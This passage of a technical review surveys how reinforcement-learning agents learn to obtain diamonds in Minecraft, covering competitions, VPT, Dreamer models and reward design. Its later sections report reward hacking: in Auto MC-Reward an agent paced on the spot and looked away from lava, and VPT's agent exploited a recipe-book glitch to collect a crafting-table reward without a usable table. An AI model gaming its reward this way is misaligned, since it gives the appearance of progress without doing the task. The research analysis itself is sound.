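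Mao and colleagues explain why an agent can't simply switch policies whenever it receives a milestone reward. The schedule rewards the first log, but a wooden pickaxe takes at least three, so an agent that moved on after that first reward would be stuck. The rewards indicate that the agent is making progress, but not when it is ready for the next stage.

The recordings also made exploration easier by narrowing the choice of actions. Teams used a clustering algorithm to sort the recorded actions into groups of similar ones, and the agent then chose among the groups. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021), that year's winning entry, needed only three groups for the stage that makes a furnace. With so few options in a short stage, choosing at random worked about as well as careful imitation, though it is hopeless across the whole diamond task. The agent completed the furnace stage in 87 percent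 of its attempts.

For finding iron ore, Lin and colleagues added a learned reward. They trained a network $D$ to distinguish states from successful attempts from states in failed ones, and gave the agent an extra reward on reaching a new state $s'$:

$$\bar r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } D(s') > 0.9 \\ -1 & \text{if } D(s') < 0.1 \end{cases}$$

The learned reward guided the search, while the written reward still defined success. This keeps the learned reward from changing the goal, but its network has nothing to learn from until the agent has succeeded a few times.

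Lin and colleagues used the same method for the diamond stage, where it failed completely. Their agent succeeded in 46 percent of its attempts at iron ore, 11 percent of those at an iron pickaxe and none of those at a diamond. Multiplied along the chain, their figures imply an iron pickaxe in just under 4 percent of episodes. They trained on 4 million steps, or 222 full-length episodes, so even the finished agent would have had only about eight chances to look for a diamond in that time. (These rates also imply an average score above 100, which fits the team's own tests. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower official score to an update of the MineRL software.)

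Scheller and colleagues trained their agent first by imitating people and then with reinforcement learning. They came third in the 2019 competition and measured what each part of the training contributed.

| Training | Average score | Best single episode |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16.2 | 163 |
| Imitation, then plain reinforcement learning | 2.9 | 35 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with all their additions | 39.9 | 163 |

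Plain reinforcement learning made the imitating agent much worse, even though the reward was sound. Scheller and colleagues attributed this to forgetting. The agent reached the early stages far more often than the later ones, so most of its updates came from collecting logs and making planks, and they overwrote what it had learned from people about stone and iron. The most important additions were experience replay, which repeatedly trains the agent on stored past steps, and a penalty for drifting away from earlier behaviour. They also stopped the algorithm from discouraging actions that turned out worse than predicted, because its predictions were unreliable.

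In the last column, a score of 163 means the episode got as far as iron ore. Imitation alone had already reached iron ore in its best episode. The agent had learned how to get there from the demonstrations, and 8 million steps of practice with the reward made good episodes more common without taking it any further.

The 2019 winner, ForgER, replayed both human recordings and its own experience. It kept the two in separate stores, varied how much it drew from each, and gradually discarded the poorer recordings. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) claims that ForgER solves the diamond task in MineRL, although the competition version never found a diamond.

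Outside the competition, *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) used recordings to change when the reward arrives. The method lines up a few successful games, as biologists line up related genetic sequences, to find the events they share. It then moves reward from the end of the game to those events, in effect deriving milestones from demonstrations instead of writing them by hand. Patil and colleagues report that their agent could mine a diamond, "though not frequently".

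### The first diamonds

In 2021 the organisers added an introductory track without most of the restrictions. Teams could use readable actions, scripts and their own rewards, with no limit on training. The two best teams in this track, WinOrGoHome and X3, also took the top two places in the main track, so their results can be compared under both sets of rules.

WinOrGoHome scored 22.97 in the main track with an agent that only imitated people. In the introductory track, it used reinforcement learning without hierarchy, scored 645.55, and found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. This agent trained on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the main track's limit. The team also chose 20 useful actions by hand, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and wrote a more elaborate reward for progress through the items.

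Because so much changed at once, the result can't show which change mattered most, but it makes it hard to attribute the main track's failures to the task or the reward alone. Kanervisto and colleagues list the strict limit on training among the causes. The main track shows that a sound reward with milestones was not enough within 8 million steps, but not how the same agents would have done with 300 times as many. Separating the effect of milestones from that of hierarchy would take a controlled experiment, because the ranked entries also differed in their networks, action lists and use of recordings.

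X3, the team behind JueWu-MC, scripted almost everything. Its program followed fixed rules for each stage, with commands such as one that kept attacking until the inventory changed, and it recognised certain blocks by their colour. It used learning only to chop trees. The team reported an iron pickaxe in 70 percent of runs and a diamond in 10 percent. Those rates would give an average score of at least 485, but its official score was 442.38, so they are probably a little high. Even so, the scripted agent got much further than the team's learning agent did in the main track.

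The script helped with steps such as making a wooden pickaxe, which requires a player to craft a table, place it, face it and give the right command. The reward is immediate, but the player needs to do this only once per episode, so a learning agent gets few examples in 444 episodes. Kanervisto and colleagues found that many agents in the main track failed at this step. A programmer who knows the recipe can handle the crafting command with one if-then statement. Finding and reaching a tree is much harder to script, and learning worked better for that.

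The script's author defined success the same way as everyone else, as a diamond in the inventory. The script added knowledge of how to get one, which that definition doesn't include. This knowledge was incomplete because a recipe doesn't show where the diamonds are, and only about one in seven of X3's runs with an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond.

A script could also help with the house task, for instance by building the same cottage in every village. That would remove the difficulty of constructing four walls and a roof, but people would still have to judge whether the cottage suited the village.

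## Experiments that keep the diamond goal and change how the agent reaches it

A controlled experiment can separate influences that the competitions mixed together if it gives every agent the same reward and varies only what the agent can do when training starts. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI came close to this in 2022 with Video PreTraining (VPT). Their agent played with a keyboard and mouse and had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which requires finding three diamonds.

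### Recovering key presses from online video

People have posted an enormous number of Minecraft videos online, but behavioural cloning can't use them directly because they don't include the player's key presses. VPT infers the key presses from the video and then trains on them.

1. Hired players recorded 1,962 hours of play, mostly with no instruction except to play as usual. The software stored their key presses and mouse movements along with the images.
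2. A network learned from these recordings to infer the player's actions from the images.
3. The team found about 270,000 hours of video with searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners". A filter removed segments with overlays or from other versions of the game, which left about 70,000 hours.
4. The network from step 2 labelled this video with the actions it inferred.
5. A policy with half a billion parameters learned by behavioural cloning to predict those actions.
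6. Reinforcement learning then trained a smaller version of this policy in the game.

The network in step 2 is an inverse dynamics model. It estimates

$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_T),$$

the probability of each action at step $t$ given a whole clip of $T$ frames, including the frames that come after $t$. A policy has only $o_1$ to $o_t$. Hindsight makes the job much easier. If the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, whereas predicting the swing beforehand would mean guessing what the player was about to do. On recordings that it had not trained on, the model got 90.6 percent of key presses right. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 hours of labelled play, at a cost of about 2,000 dollars, would have served nearly as well.

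With cloning alone, the agent made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, against 5.44 for the hired players, and got no further along the chain. Smaller clones made no crafting tables until they had trained on more than 5,000 hours of video. Early clones also often pressed nothing in more than 95 percent of steps, compared with 35 percent for people, until the team removed idle frames from the data.

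### Four training runs under one reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, Baker and colleagues rewarded the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and used the same rewards in four runs. One run started from a random network and one from the general clone. The other two started from an "early-game" model, which is the general clone after further cloning on videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "let's play episode 1". A full run lasted about 1.3 million episodes.

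| Starting policy | Average reward | Items obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Almost 0 | A few sticks, and logs only unreliably |
| General clone | About 13 | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | About 25 | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
| Early-game model, with no penalty for drifting | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The random network got its sticks by breaking leaves, which sometimes drop them. It had the same milestone rewards as the others, starting with the first log, but they made almost no difference because it so rarely earned one. The general clone got stuck further along for the same reason. It could mine iron ore and make a furnace, and an ingot would have earned it more reward, but Baker and colleagues think it was too unlikely to use the furnace even when it had the materials. In the earlier notation, one small $q_i$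 in the middle of the chain was enough to prevent further progress.

After reinforcement learning, the early-game model got past the furnace stage, making an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, finding diamonds in almost 20 percent and making a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Hired players with the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 percent within ten minutes. The agent was therefore ahead on iron pickaxes and roughly level on diamonds, but far behind on diamond pickaxes. About four in five of the players who found diamonds also made the pickaxe, compared with one in eight of the agent's episodes that reached diamonds. The comparison probably favors the agent a little, because the players had 20 minutes for the task and may have paced themselves for that.

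Baker and colleagues say they trained each model only once because of the cost of computing. The runs also differed in a few settings besides the starting policy. For example, the random network received a standard bonus for varied actions instead of the penalty for drifting. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between almost nothing and 25.

### Keeping skills that have not paid off yet

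The penalty for drifting deserves a closer look because removing it undid most of the benefit of the videos. It adds to the training loss the term

$$\rho \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta) = \rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{pt}}(a) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{pt}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{pt}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and both depend on what the agent has seen. The term grows large when the new policy almost never takes an action that the old one took often.

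The early-game model could already collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables, so it earned those rewards immediately. Other skills it had learned from the videos, such as using a wooden pickaxe, would earn rewards only after several earlier steps had succeeded. Without the penalty, training on the early rewards changed the network and seems to have erased these later skills before the agent had a chance to use them. The agent stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, still obtaining only the four items it could obtain at the start. Baker and colleagues had tried five learning rates for this run and kept the best. Scheller's team had seen the same kind of forgetting in the 2019 competition.

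The penalty also changes how the agent explores. A common exploration method rewards the policy for varying its actions, which in practice makes it press keys at random when no action seems better. With the penalty, a policy in that situation instead does what a person might do next.

A penalty like this changes the objective, though, because the agent gives up some reward to resemble people. Baker and colleagues therefore started $\rho$ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training. It would have fallen to about 0.027 by the end, leaving the reward to dominate.

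### Cloning people who were building houses

One of the VPT experiments used recordings of a building task. Baker and colleagues asked players to build a basic house in ten minutes from wood, sand and dirt, and collected about 420 hours of recordings. After further cloning on these, the general model made 213 times as many crafting tables and 59 times as many planks as before. It also made wooden and stone tools for the first time.

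This is because the recordings contained many clear examples of the early steps in the diamond chain. Many players spent their first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools before gathering blocks and starting to build.

The results count items, and nobody scored the houses. The number of crafting tables is a poor measure of building. Taken at face value, 213 times 0.19 is about 40 crafting tables an hour, while the hired players made five or six and a builder needs one or two. The model had learned to craft, but the figures don't show whether it ever completed a wall.

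The house recordings turned out to be the weaker preparation for diamonds. In preliminary runs with slightly different settings, reinforcement learning from the house-building clone improved faster at first and did better on the first few items, but the early-game model overtook it after about 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron.

### Learning in an imagined game

VPT needed human play to make the early items reachable. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2025, uses no human data. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action, and practises inside it.

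In each training cycle, the agent plays the real game and stores what happens. The world model learns to compress each observation into a state and to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Starting from stored moments, the agent then uses the model to simulate about 15 steps at a time, less than a second of play, and adjusts its policy according to the predicted rewards. A separate network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond those 15 steps.

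A simple Q-learning agent stalls before its first success. A world model helps with this because it can learn from every image, including those from episodes in which the agent received no reward. Hafner and colleagues switched off parts of the training on a set of 14 tasks and found that performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations and much less on learning to predict rewards.

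DreamerV3 still had milestone rewards. Hafner and colleagues call the rewards sparse, but the agent received 1 point for the first of each of twelve items, from log to diamond, plus or minus 0.01 for each heart of health regained or lost. They did not test whether the health rewards helped. The milestones probably mattered a lot, because the algorithm discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step. A reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, is worth 5 percent of its full value, and one 10,000 steps away is worth practically nothing. According to Baker and colleagues, people often need more than 10,000 actions between the iron pickaxe and the diamond. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent with a world model could find diamonds if it were rewarded only for diamonds.

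Equal rewards also favor caution more than the competition's reward schedule did. An agent that always makes an iron pickaxe and never finds a diamond earns 11 of the 12 points. To be sure of beating it, a policy would need to find diamonds in 11 of 12 episodes (92 percent), compared with 35 percent under the competition's schedule. This flaw had little chance to matter, because DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points after 100 million steps, less than the cautious agent's 11.

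The environment was easier than VPT's in several ways.

- As in the diamond competitions, each crafting step was a single command, and the agent received item counts along with a small image.
- The agent also received the highest count of each item so far, which tells it which milestones it has already collected.
- Hafner and colleagues adopted the block-breaking setting of *Multi-task curriculum learning*, which deals with the obstacle in front of the first log.
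- A jump command kept the key pressed for a fifth of a second, since a single step was too short to trigger a jump.

They also fixed the success check. The original environment ended the episode when the agent broke diamond ore, sometimes before it had picked up the diamond, so many successful episodes ended without the reward. Someone had to play the game by hand to notice the error, even though checking for a diamond is easy in principle.

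All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, but by the end of training they found diamonds in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

Hafner and colleagues also trained three standard algorithms without world models, with the same rewards and number of steps. IMPALA averaged 7.1 points, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1, and none found a diamond. Since all four algorithms had the same reward, the difference came from how well each one explored and learned.

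Rainbow's result also shows how much the environment matters. In the 2020 competition, a Rainbow agent that did not imitate people collected less than one log per episode. Here the same algorithm got through about half of the chain with 12.5 times as many steps, actions with readable meanings and easier block-breaking. The effect of these changes was at least as striking as the gap between Rainbow and DreamerV3.

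### Diamonds from recordings alone

Dreamer 4 (2025) learns entirely from recordings of human play and never interacts with the game during training. Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of the labelled play that OpenAI had collected for VPT. They were motivated by robotics, where letting a half-trained machine practise in the real world can be slow or dangerous.

The world model first learns to predict the next image from earlier images and the player's actions. The team then adds two outputs to it, a reward model and a policy that imitates the players. Finally, the policy practises inside the world model to earn the predicted rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to its original, imitating version.

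The learned reward model is unusually safe. The recordings came with a record of game events, such as a player mining a log or making a furnace. Hafner and colleagues chose 20 of these events as tasks and trained the reward model to predict from the video whether each moment completed a given task (labelled 1) or not (labelled 0). The labels came from the game's own data and involved no human opinion. The final evaluation counted real items in the real game, so an error in the reward model could lower the measured success rate but could not inflate it.

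Each imagined attempt starts from a moment in a player's recording, which also eases exploration. An agent that has never made an iron pickaxe can practise from a moment when a player is already holding one. Half of the training sequences came from stretches in which a player completed one of the 20 tasks.

During evaluation, the agent followed a fixed list of 25 prompts that Hafner and colleagues wrote in advance. The list starts with ten logs and twenty planks, goes through the tools, and ends with an instruction to mine diamonds for the rest of the episode. Like X3's script in the 2021 competition, it contains knowledge of the recipes, but here the agent still has to carry out every instruction with a mouse and keyboard. Asking for ten logs also avoids the problem Mao's team found with moving on at the first reward.

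The experiment included several simpler agents, each with 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes.

| Training | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT's early-game clone, without reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cloning from scratch, with prompts | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on top of the world model, no prompts | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on top of the world model, with prompts | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
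| The same, plus practice in the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

A rate of 0.7 percent is only seven diamonds, and the zeros in the last column do not prove that the other agents could never find one, so the iron pickaxe is a better comparison. Starting from the world model instead of from scratch raised the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6 to 16.9 percent, and practice in the world model raised it further to 29.0 percent. The prompts mattered just as much, since the same clone almost never made an iron pickaxe without them.

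Dreamer 4's world model simulates Minecraft imperfectly. Its context covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. But it is much better than its predecessors. When people tried 16 short tasks inside the models, such as building a small wall, they completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the earlier model Oasis. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that the player had not built. A policy that practised building in such a world could wrongly learn that placing a few blocks is enough to complete a large structure.

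### Why the diamond rates are not comparable

VPT's figure of almost 20 percent, DreamerV3's 0.4 percent and Dreamer 4's 0.7 percent are not directly comparable because the agents faced quite different tasks.

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 128×128 image | 64×64 image and item counts | 640×360 image |
| Crafting | With the mouse, in menus | One command per item | With the mouse, in menus |
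| Human recordings | About 2,000 labelled hours and 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 labelled hours |
| Practice in the game | About 194,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

VPT had the highest success rate despite having the shortest episodes, so its lead is larger than the percentages suggest. It also had about 140 times as much practice in the game as DreamerV3. VPT's cloning stage used 720 graphics processors for nine days, and its later training used 80 for six days, while DreamerV3 used one for nine days. A VPT agent that died lost its items and restarted near its original position in the same episode, whereas death ended the episode for DreamerV3.

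Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 substantially outperforms VPT's offline agent with 100 times less data. This is true of the cloned policy in the table above, which had no reinforcement learning, but the comparison does not cover the version of VPT that found diamonds. The factor of 100 is based on the 270,000 hours of video before filtering. VPT trained on 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

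Results can be misleading to compare when one paper reports an average count and another reports a success rate. Baker and colleagues report that the general clone made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour. In the Dreamer 4 experiments, what appears to be the same clone made a crafting table in 1.7 percent of hour-long episodes. Both figures can be right only if a successful episode produced about 11 tables on average. Comparisons are safest within one paper, where the conditions match.

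### Language models as planners

Dreamer 4's agent needed people to write its list of prompts. In some 2026 agents, a language model writes the instructions instead, based on its training and its observations of the game. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) pairs a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, with a small controller that has the same design as DreamerV3. The large model checks the game from time to time and writes an instruction. The controller reacts at every step and signals when it has finished. While the controller works, the large model plans ahead.

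The controller has to follow instructions, but Tang and colleagues had no recordings of people following any. They let the controller play, had GPT-4o describe short stretches of its play, and trained it to repeat the actions in each stretch when given its description. They also kept training it with the game's reward.

On ObtainDiamond, the controller scored 11.7 with GPT-4o as its planner and 8.2 alone. GPT-4o scored 10.4 when it chose the actions itself, so most of the benefit on this task came from the planner. A retrained DreamerV3 scored 8.6, and JARVIS-1, an earlier agent with a language-model planner, scored 12.3. These scores are not diamond rates, and they cannot be simple counts of the twelve milestones because one of them is above 12.

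A further test by Tang and colleagues shows that the content of the instructions affected the score. With a different planner, a controller trained on GPT-4o's descriptions scored 11.1, while one trained on random strings of text scored 8.3, about the same as one with no instructions. A controller trained on labels taken directly from the game's internal records scored 11.4, slightly higher than the one trained on GPT-4o's descriptions.

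The highest diamond rate in this group of experiments comes from *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, October 2026). Su, Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of files for storing its experience, and report that the model completed a task named Mine Diamond from Scratch "in all instances".

The system stores the images, actions and outcomes of each stretch of play in a searchable index. The model also writes notes, such as where a cave is or which entrance is blocked, and keeps a current plan and reusable procedures. When a note seems doubtful, the model can check the original image. The agent improves during play by improving these files. This memory lets it return to a mine it left hours ago, which Dreamer 4 could not do with its nine seconds of context.

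The 100 percent rate is not directly comparable with VPT's 20 percent, because the task comes from another benchmark, MCU, and GPT-6 Astra already has broad knowledge from its own training, presumably including the recipes and the depth at which diamonds lie. It does not have to discover the chain of steps by trial and error, so the original exploration problem hardly arises. It still has to search for resources, and longer chains remain a challenge. On a harder task with 24 milestones leading up to killing the Ender Dragon, Su and colleagues report that the same system reached 16, against 12.7 for the best alternative.

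### What carries over to the house

Recordings, world models and written plans all made diamonds easier to reach without needing a better definition of success. Much of this should also help an agent that builds. VPT's method could imitate the many online videos of people building houses, a person can already build a small wall inside Dreamer 4's world model, and a language model can list the steps for building a house from foundation to roof.

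Dreamer 4 could learn a reward because the recordings were labeled with events such as mining a diamond. Learning a reward for building is harder because the game logs each block a player places but has no event for completing a house that suits its village.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to get an agent to build a house without using a reward. Players in videos often announce their plans, so the team also trained some models on the captions, hoping that a sentence such as "I am going to build a house" would later prompt the matching behaviour. The models became weakly steerable, but even a model that responded perfectly would only build the sort of house that players tend to build after announcing that plan.

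## Experiments with intermediate rewards, and a case where the agent exploited them

DreamerV3 and the VPT agents that found diamonds all trained with rewards for the items on the way to a diamond, so we can't tell from their results how much those rewards contributed. Other researchers have varied the rewards, and in some of their experiments agents learned the whole chain of items with intermediate rewards but almost nothing without them. Agents also found ways to collect these rewards without making progress, including in one case in VPT.

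### Subtask rewards against a reward for the diamond alone

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent trained only on the environment's reward for mining a diamond with one that also received rewards for subtasks. Both agents trained in Craftium, a platform with a randomly generated, Minecraft-like world, where an agent must gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond.

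GPT-4o worked out the subtasks from a description of the task and wrote them down as a reward machine, the kind of automaton that Corazza's team studied. Each state of the machine stands for one subtask. GPT-4o also wrote short Python functions that detect when the agent has completed a subtask, and an instruction in English for each state. A critic model reviewed the drafts, and a person could approve or correct them. At each step the agent then received

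$$R_t^{\text{total}} = R_t + R_t^{\text{RM}},$$

the environment's own reward plus whatever the machine paid for a completed subtask.

Both agents learned with PPO. The agent given only the diamond reward made minimal progress, while the one given the reward machine consistently completed the whole sequence. The results are averages over three training runs.

The second agent also had the advantage of receiving the current subtask's instruction as an input to its policy. Creus Castanver and colleagues tested the effects of rewards and instructions separately only in a different setting, where one agent had to learn several small grid puzzles at once. Instructions without subtask rewards gave a weak signal that faded as the number of puzzles grew. The agent could learn from subtask rewards alone, though less well than with both. The rewards therefore probably explain most of the improvement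 in Craftium too, but the grid-puzzle experiment can't confirm this.

On three harder puzzles with keys and doors, an agent with a curiosity bonus, which rewards anything unfamiliar, made no progress. The agent with generated subtask rewards solved all three, because those rewards drew on GPT-4o's knowledge of which unfamiliar things lead to the goal.

The paper also claims a theoretical guarantee that a well-designed machine, like potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. The guarantee still depends on someone designing the machine well, and in particular on making sure its Python functions detect the right events.

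### Paying for enough of each item

The designer of a milestone reward also has to decide how many of each item to reward. The diamond competition rewarded only the first log, although a wooden pickaxe takes at least three. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues, 2021) instead used a shaped reward on ObtainDiamond, which the agent received each time it obtained an item it needed, until it had the required number.

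They tested the change on a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-learning with a neural network. The plain agent trained on the competition's milestone rewards. A second version had the shaped reward and a separate policy for each item, and a third also replaced the crafting policies with short scripts. Each version had five training runs and an evaluation of 200 episodes.

| Agent | Average score | Average of the best run | Best single episode |
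|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep Q-network | 3.8 | 5.4 | 35 |
| With shaped reward and separate policies | 4.5 | 5.4 | 99 |
| With scripted crafting as well | 33.5 | 41.4 | 547 |

The shaped reward and the separate policies together added 0.7 points, which is less than the spread between training runs. The final scores are only for the two changes combined, so the effect of each is unclear from them. The best episodes improved more clearly. Under the competition's reward schedule, a score of 35 means that the agent reached cobblestone, 99 means a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and 547 means an iron pickaxe.

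Scripted crafting raised the average more than sevenfold. X3's scripted entry in the 2021 competition had also suggested that scripting helps. A milestone reward for a wooden pickaxe helps an agent only if it sometimes makes one, and the script ensured that it did.

The limit on how many items earn a reward prevents the endless collecting that MineRL's dense version of the task allows. If the recipes need eleven blocks of cobblestone, the twelfth earns no reward, and the agent can only earn more by moving on to other items. A limit that is too high rewards stockpiling, while one that is too low leaves some of the needed items unrewarded, as happens when only the first log earns a reward.

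### Reward code that a language model writes and revises

*Auto MC-Reward* has GPT-4 write and revise the whole reward function as a Python program, rather than just choose subtasks. GPT-4 acts as a designer that writes the program, a critic that checks it for errors, and an analyst that suggests changes based on records of failed episodes.

The program receives the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and all its past positions. It returns two numbers, one for reaching the goal or suffering a disaster such as death, and one for intermediate progress. Only their signs count:

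$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\textit{sparse}) + 0.1 \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(\textit{dense}).$$

This frees GPT-4 from having to choose sensible magnitudes. It doesn't ensure that the goal outweighs the intermediate rewards, though. The agent discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so an agent that could collect 0.1 at every step indefinitely would value that at

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = 10,$$

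while reaching the goal pays at most 1.1, once.

In one experiment, the agent started deep underground with an iron pickaxe and had 60,000 steps to find diamond ore. It had already learned to play by imitating 153 hours of recordings from another program. The first reward function gave it positive reward for moving around and penalised it for losing health. GPT-4 then revised the function three times.

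| What the reward encouraged | What the agent did | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Moving | Went back and forth on the spot | Pay for places the agent has not visited |
| Visiting new places and staying healthy | Kept dying in lava | Penalise lava that stays in view |
| Keeping lava out of view | Looked up or down until the lava left the picture, and could no longer explore | Constrain how far the agent looks up or down |

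After the last revision, the agent turned left or right when it saw lava and kept searching, as the researchers wanted. Both exploits in the table came from rewards added to help the agent explore, while the goal stayed the same.

Revising the reward improved the agent's results. The imitating agent found ore in 38.9 percent of attempts before any reinforcement learning, and in 45.2 percent after training on the final reward. When it trained on the unrevised reward, produced by the designer without the critic or analyst, it found ore in 35.1 percent, slightly less often than before training. *Correlated Proxies* proposes this kind of drop below the starting policy as the test for reward hacking, but a gap of less than four points may be chance.

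Training on the reward for success alone was far worse, at 0.5 percent. The agent often got stuck with its head tilted up, unable to break the rock around it. It died in only 1.5 percent of episodes because it hardly moved. Although its reward was sound, the agent lost nearly everything it had learned by imitation, as the agent from Scheller's team had.

Some errors in reward code never show up as strange behaviour. *Auto MC-Reward* gives an example in which GPT-4 might write a penalty for touching "magma" when the game's name for the block is "lava". The code would run without errors, but the penalty would never apply, and the agent would be slow to learn to avoid lava. The critic is meant to catch such mistakes. The analyst detects less than a person watching the game would, because it reads only the last 32 steps of each long failed episode. It can tell that an agent fell into lava, but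 not that the agent had been circling it for ten minutes.

#### Being near a diamond and having one

The search task counts as a success when diamond ore is in view and less than two units away, although the description GPT-4 received says less than one metre. The agent does not have to mine the ore, so one that walked up to a diamond and then stood still or fell into lava would pass. This criterion is too loose as a measure of getting diamonds, but it is reasonable for a stage in a longer task, because an agent with an iron pickaxe needs only a few more seconds to finish.

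The 45.2 percent therefore doesn't measure how often the agent got a diamond. For the full task, starting with nothing, the team used generated rewards to improve the imitating agent at four stages (logs, cobblestone, iron ore and diamonds). In forests, the share of attempts that ended with a diamond rose from 28.8 to 36.5 percent. On plains, it rose from zero to 28.1 percent. The original imitating agent never got started there because trees are rare and it couldn't find wood.

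The reward behind that second improvement also measured closeness. It paid the agent for getting nearer to a tree and charged it for moving away. Potential-based shaping does the same, but this version kept only the sign of the change. If $d_t$ is the distance to the tree at step $t$, the intermediate reward is

$$0.1 \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(d_t - d_{t+1}),$$

and these rewards no longer cancel around a loop. An agent that crept forward for 20 steps and ran back over the same ground in 10 would gain 2 points, lose 1, and be back where it started. The trained agent evidently didn't make a habit of this, since it reached a tree in 73.4 percent of attempts, against 2.5 percent for imitation alone and 4.3 percent with a reward for success only. The loophole exists on paper, and an agent that can already walk to the tree may have little occasion to discover it.

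### What VPT paid for

Baker and colleagues wrote their reward by hand, working backwards through the recipes from the goal, a diamond pickaxe, to logs. They then added a few spare logs and items that people find useful along the way, such as coal for fuel and torches for light.

The items fall into four tiers, and the base reward doubles from one tier to the next. The reward for a single item is its tier's base reward divided by the number of that item the team expected a player to need.

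| Tier | Base reward | Items and the number that earn a reward | Most the tier can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 1 | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 11 cobblestone, and one each of crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe and furnace | 8 |
| Coal | 2 | 5 coal, 16 torches | 4 |
| Iron | 4 | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamond | 8 | Any number of diamonds (8/3 each) and diamond pickaxes (8 each) | No limit |

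Dividing each item's reward by the quantity needed stops the agent from overvaluing items it needs in bulk. If each plank earned as much reward as a crafting table, 20 planks would earn as much as 20 tables, and the agent might hoard planks instead of using four of them to make a table. With the division, the full set of planks earns a total reward of 1, the same as the one table.

An agent that makes everything up to an iron pickaxe collects 24 points. Three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe bring the total to 40. The team put no limit on the last tier so that the agent would keep mining after its first diamond pickaxe. As a result, six diamonds and no pickaxe are worth 16 points, the same as three diamonds and a pickaxe, although only the second achieves the stated goal. This probably did little harm, because an agent with three diamonds can earn 8 points by crafting the pickaxe, which is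 usually much quicker than finding three more diamonds.

Some of the numbers were wrong for the agent because they were based on what people expected to be useful. It rarely collected the spare logs, placed torches or burned coal when smelting. The torch reward is also slightly misspecified, since the agent earns it for having torches, but players want torches for the light they give once placed.

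Baker and colleagues also call parts of the reward "deceptive", meaning that the quickest way to get one item can make the next one harder to get. After making a wooden pickaxe, a sensible player spends a few seconds picking up the crafting table, which they will need again to make a stone pickaxe. But the fastest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the table behind. Taking the table earns more reward in total, but an agent that has never made a stone pickaxe has not experienced that later reward, so training at first pushes it towards leaving the table.

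### Crafting tables that the agent never made

VPT's reward also had a loophole that the 2022 paper doesn't mention in its main text or its appendix on reinforcement learning. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their builders. Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers.

Minecraft's recipe book is a menu where the player clicks on an item to fill the crafting grid with the right ingredients. If the player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the grid has filled, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted. The player keeps the ingredients but cannot use the item, and the game doesn't record a crafting event. However, VPT's reward function was based on newly obtained items, and it counted this item as one.

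The agent learned to exploit the intermediate reward for the crafting table. It collected the reward but was left without a table, so it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe and progressed no further in the task.

Rewarding only one table may have made matters worse. The limit prevented the agent from earning unlimited points with phantom tables. But if the agent had already received the reward for a phantom table, making a real one would use four planks and earn nothing immediately. The agent would then have a reason to make a real table only if it already had some prospect of using it.

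A small calculation shows when the trick is worth learning. Suppose an attempt at the trick succeeds with probability $c_f$, an attempt at real crafting succeeds with probability $c_r$, and the agent goes on to earn an average of $V$ more points once it has a real table. Real crafting is the better choice when

$$c_r(1 + V) > c_f.$$

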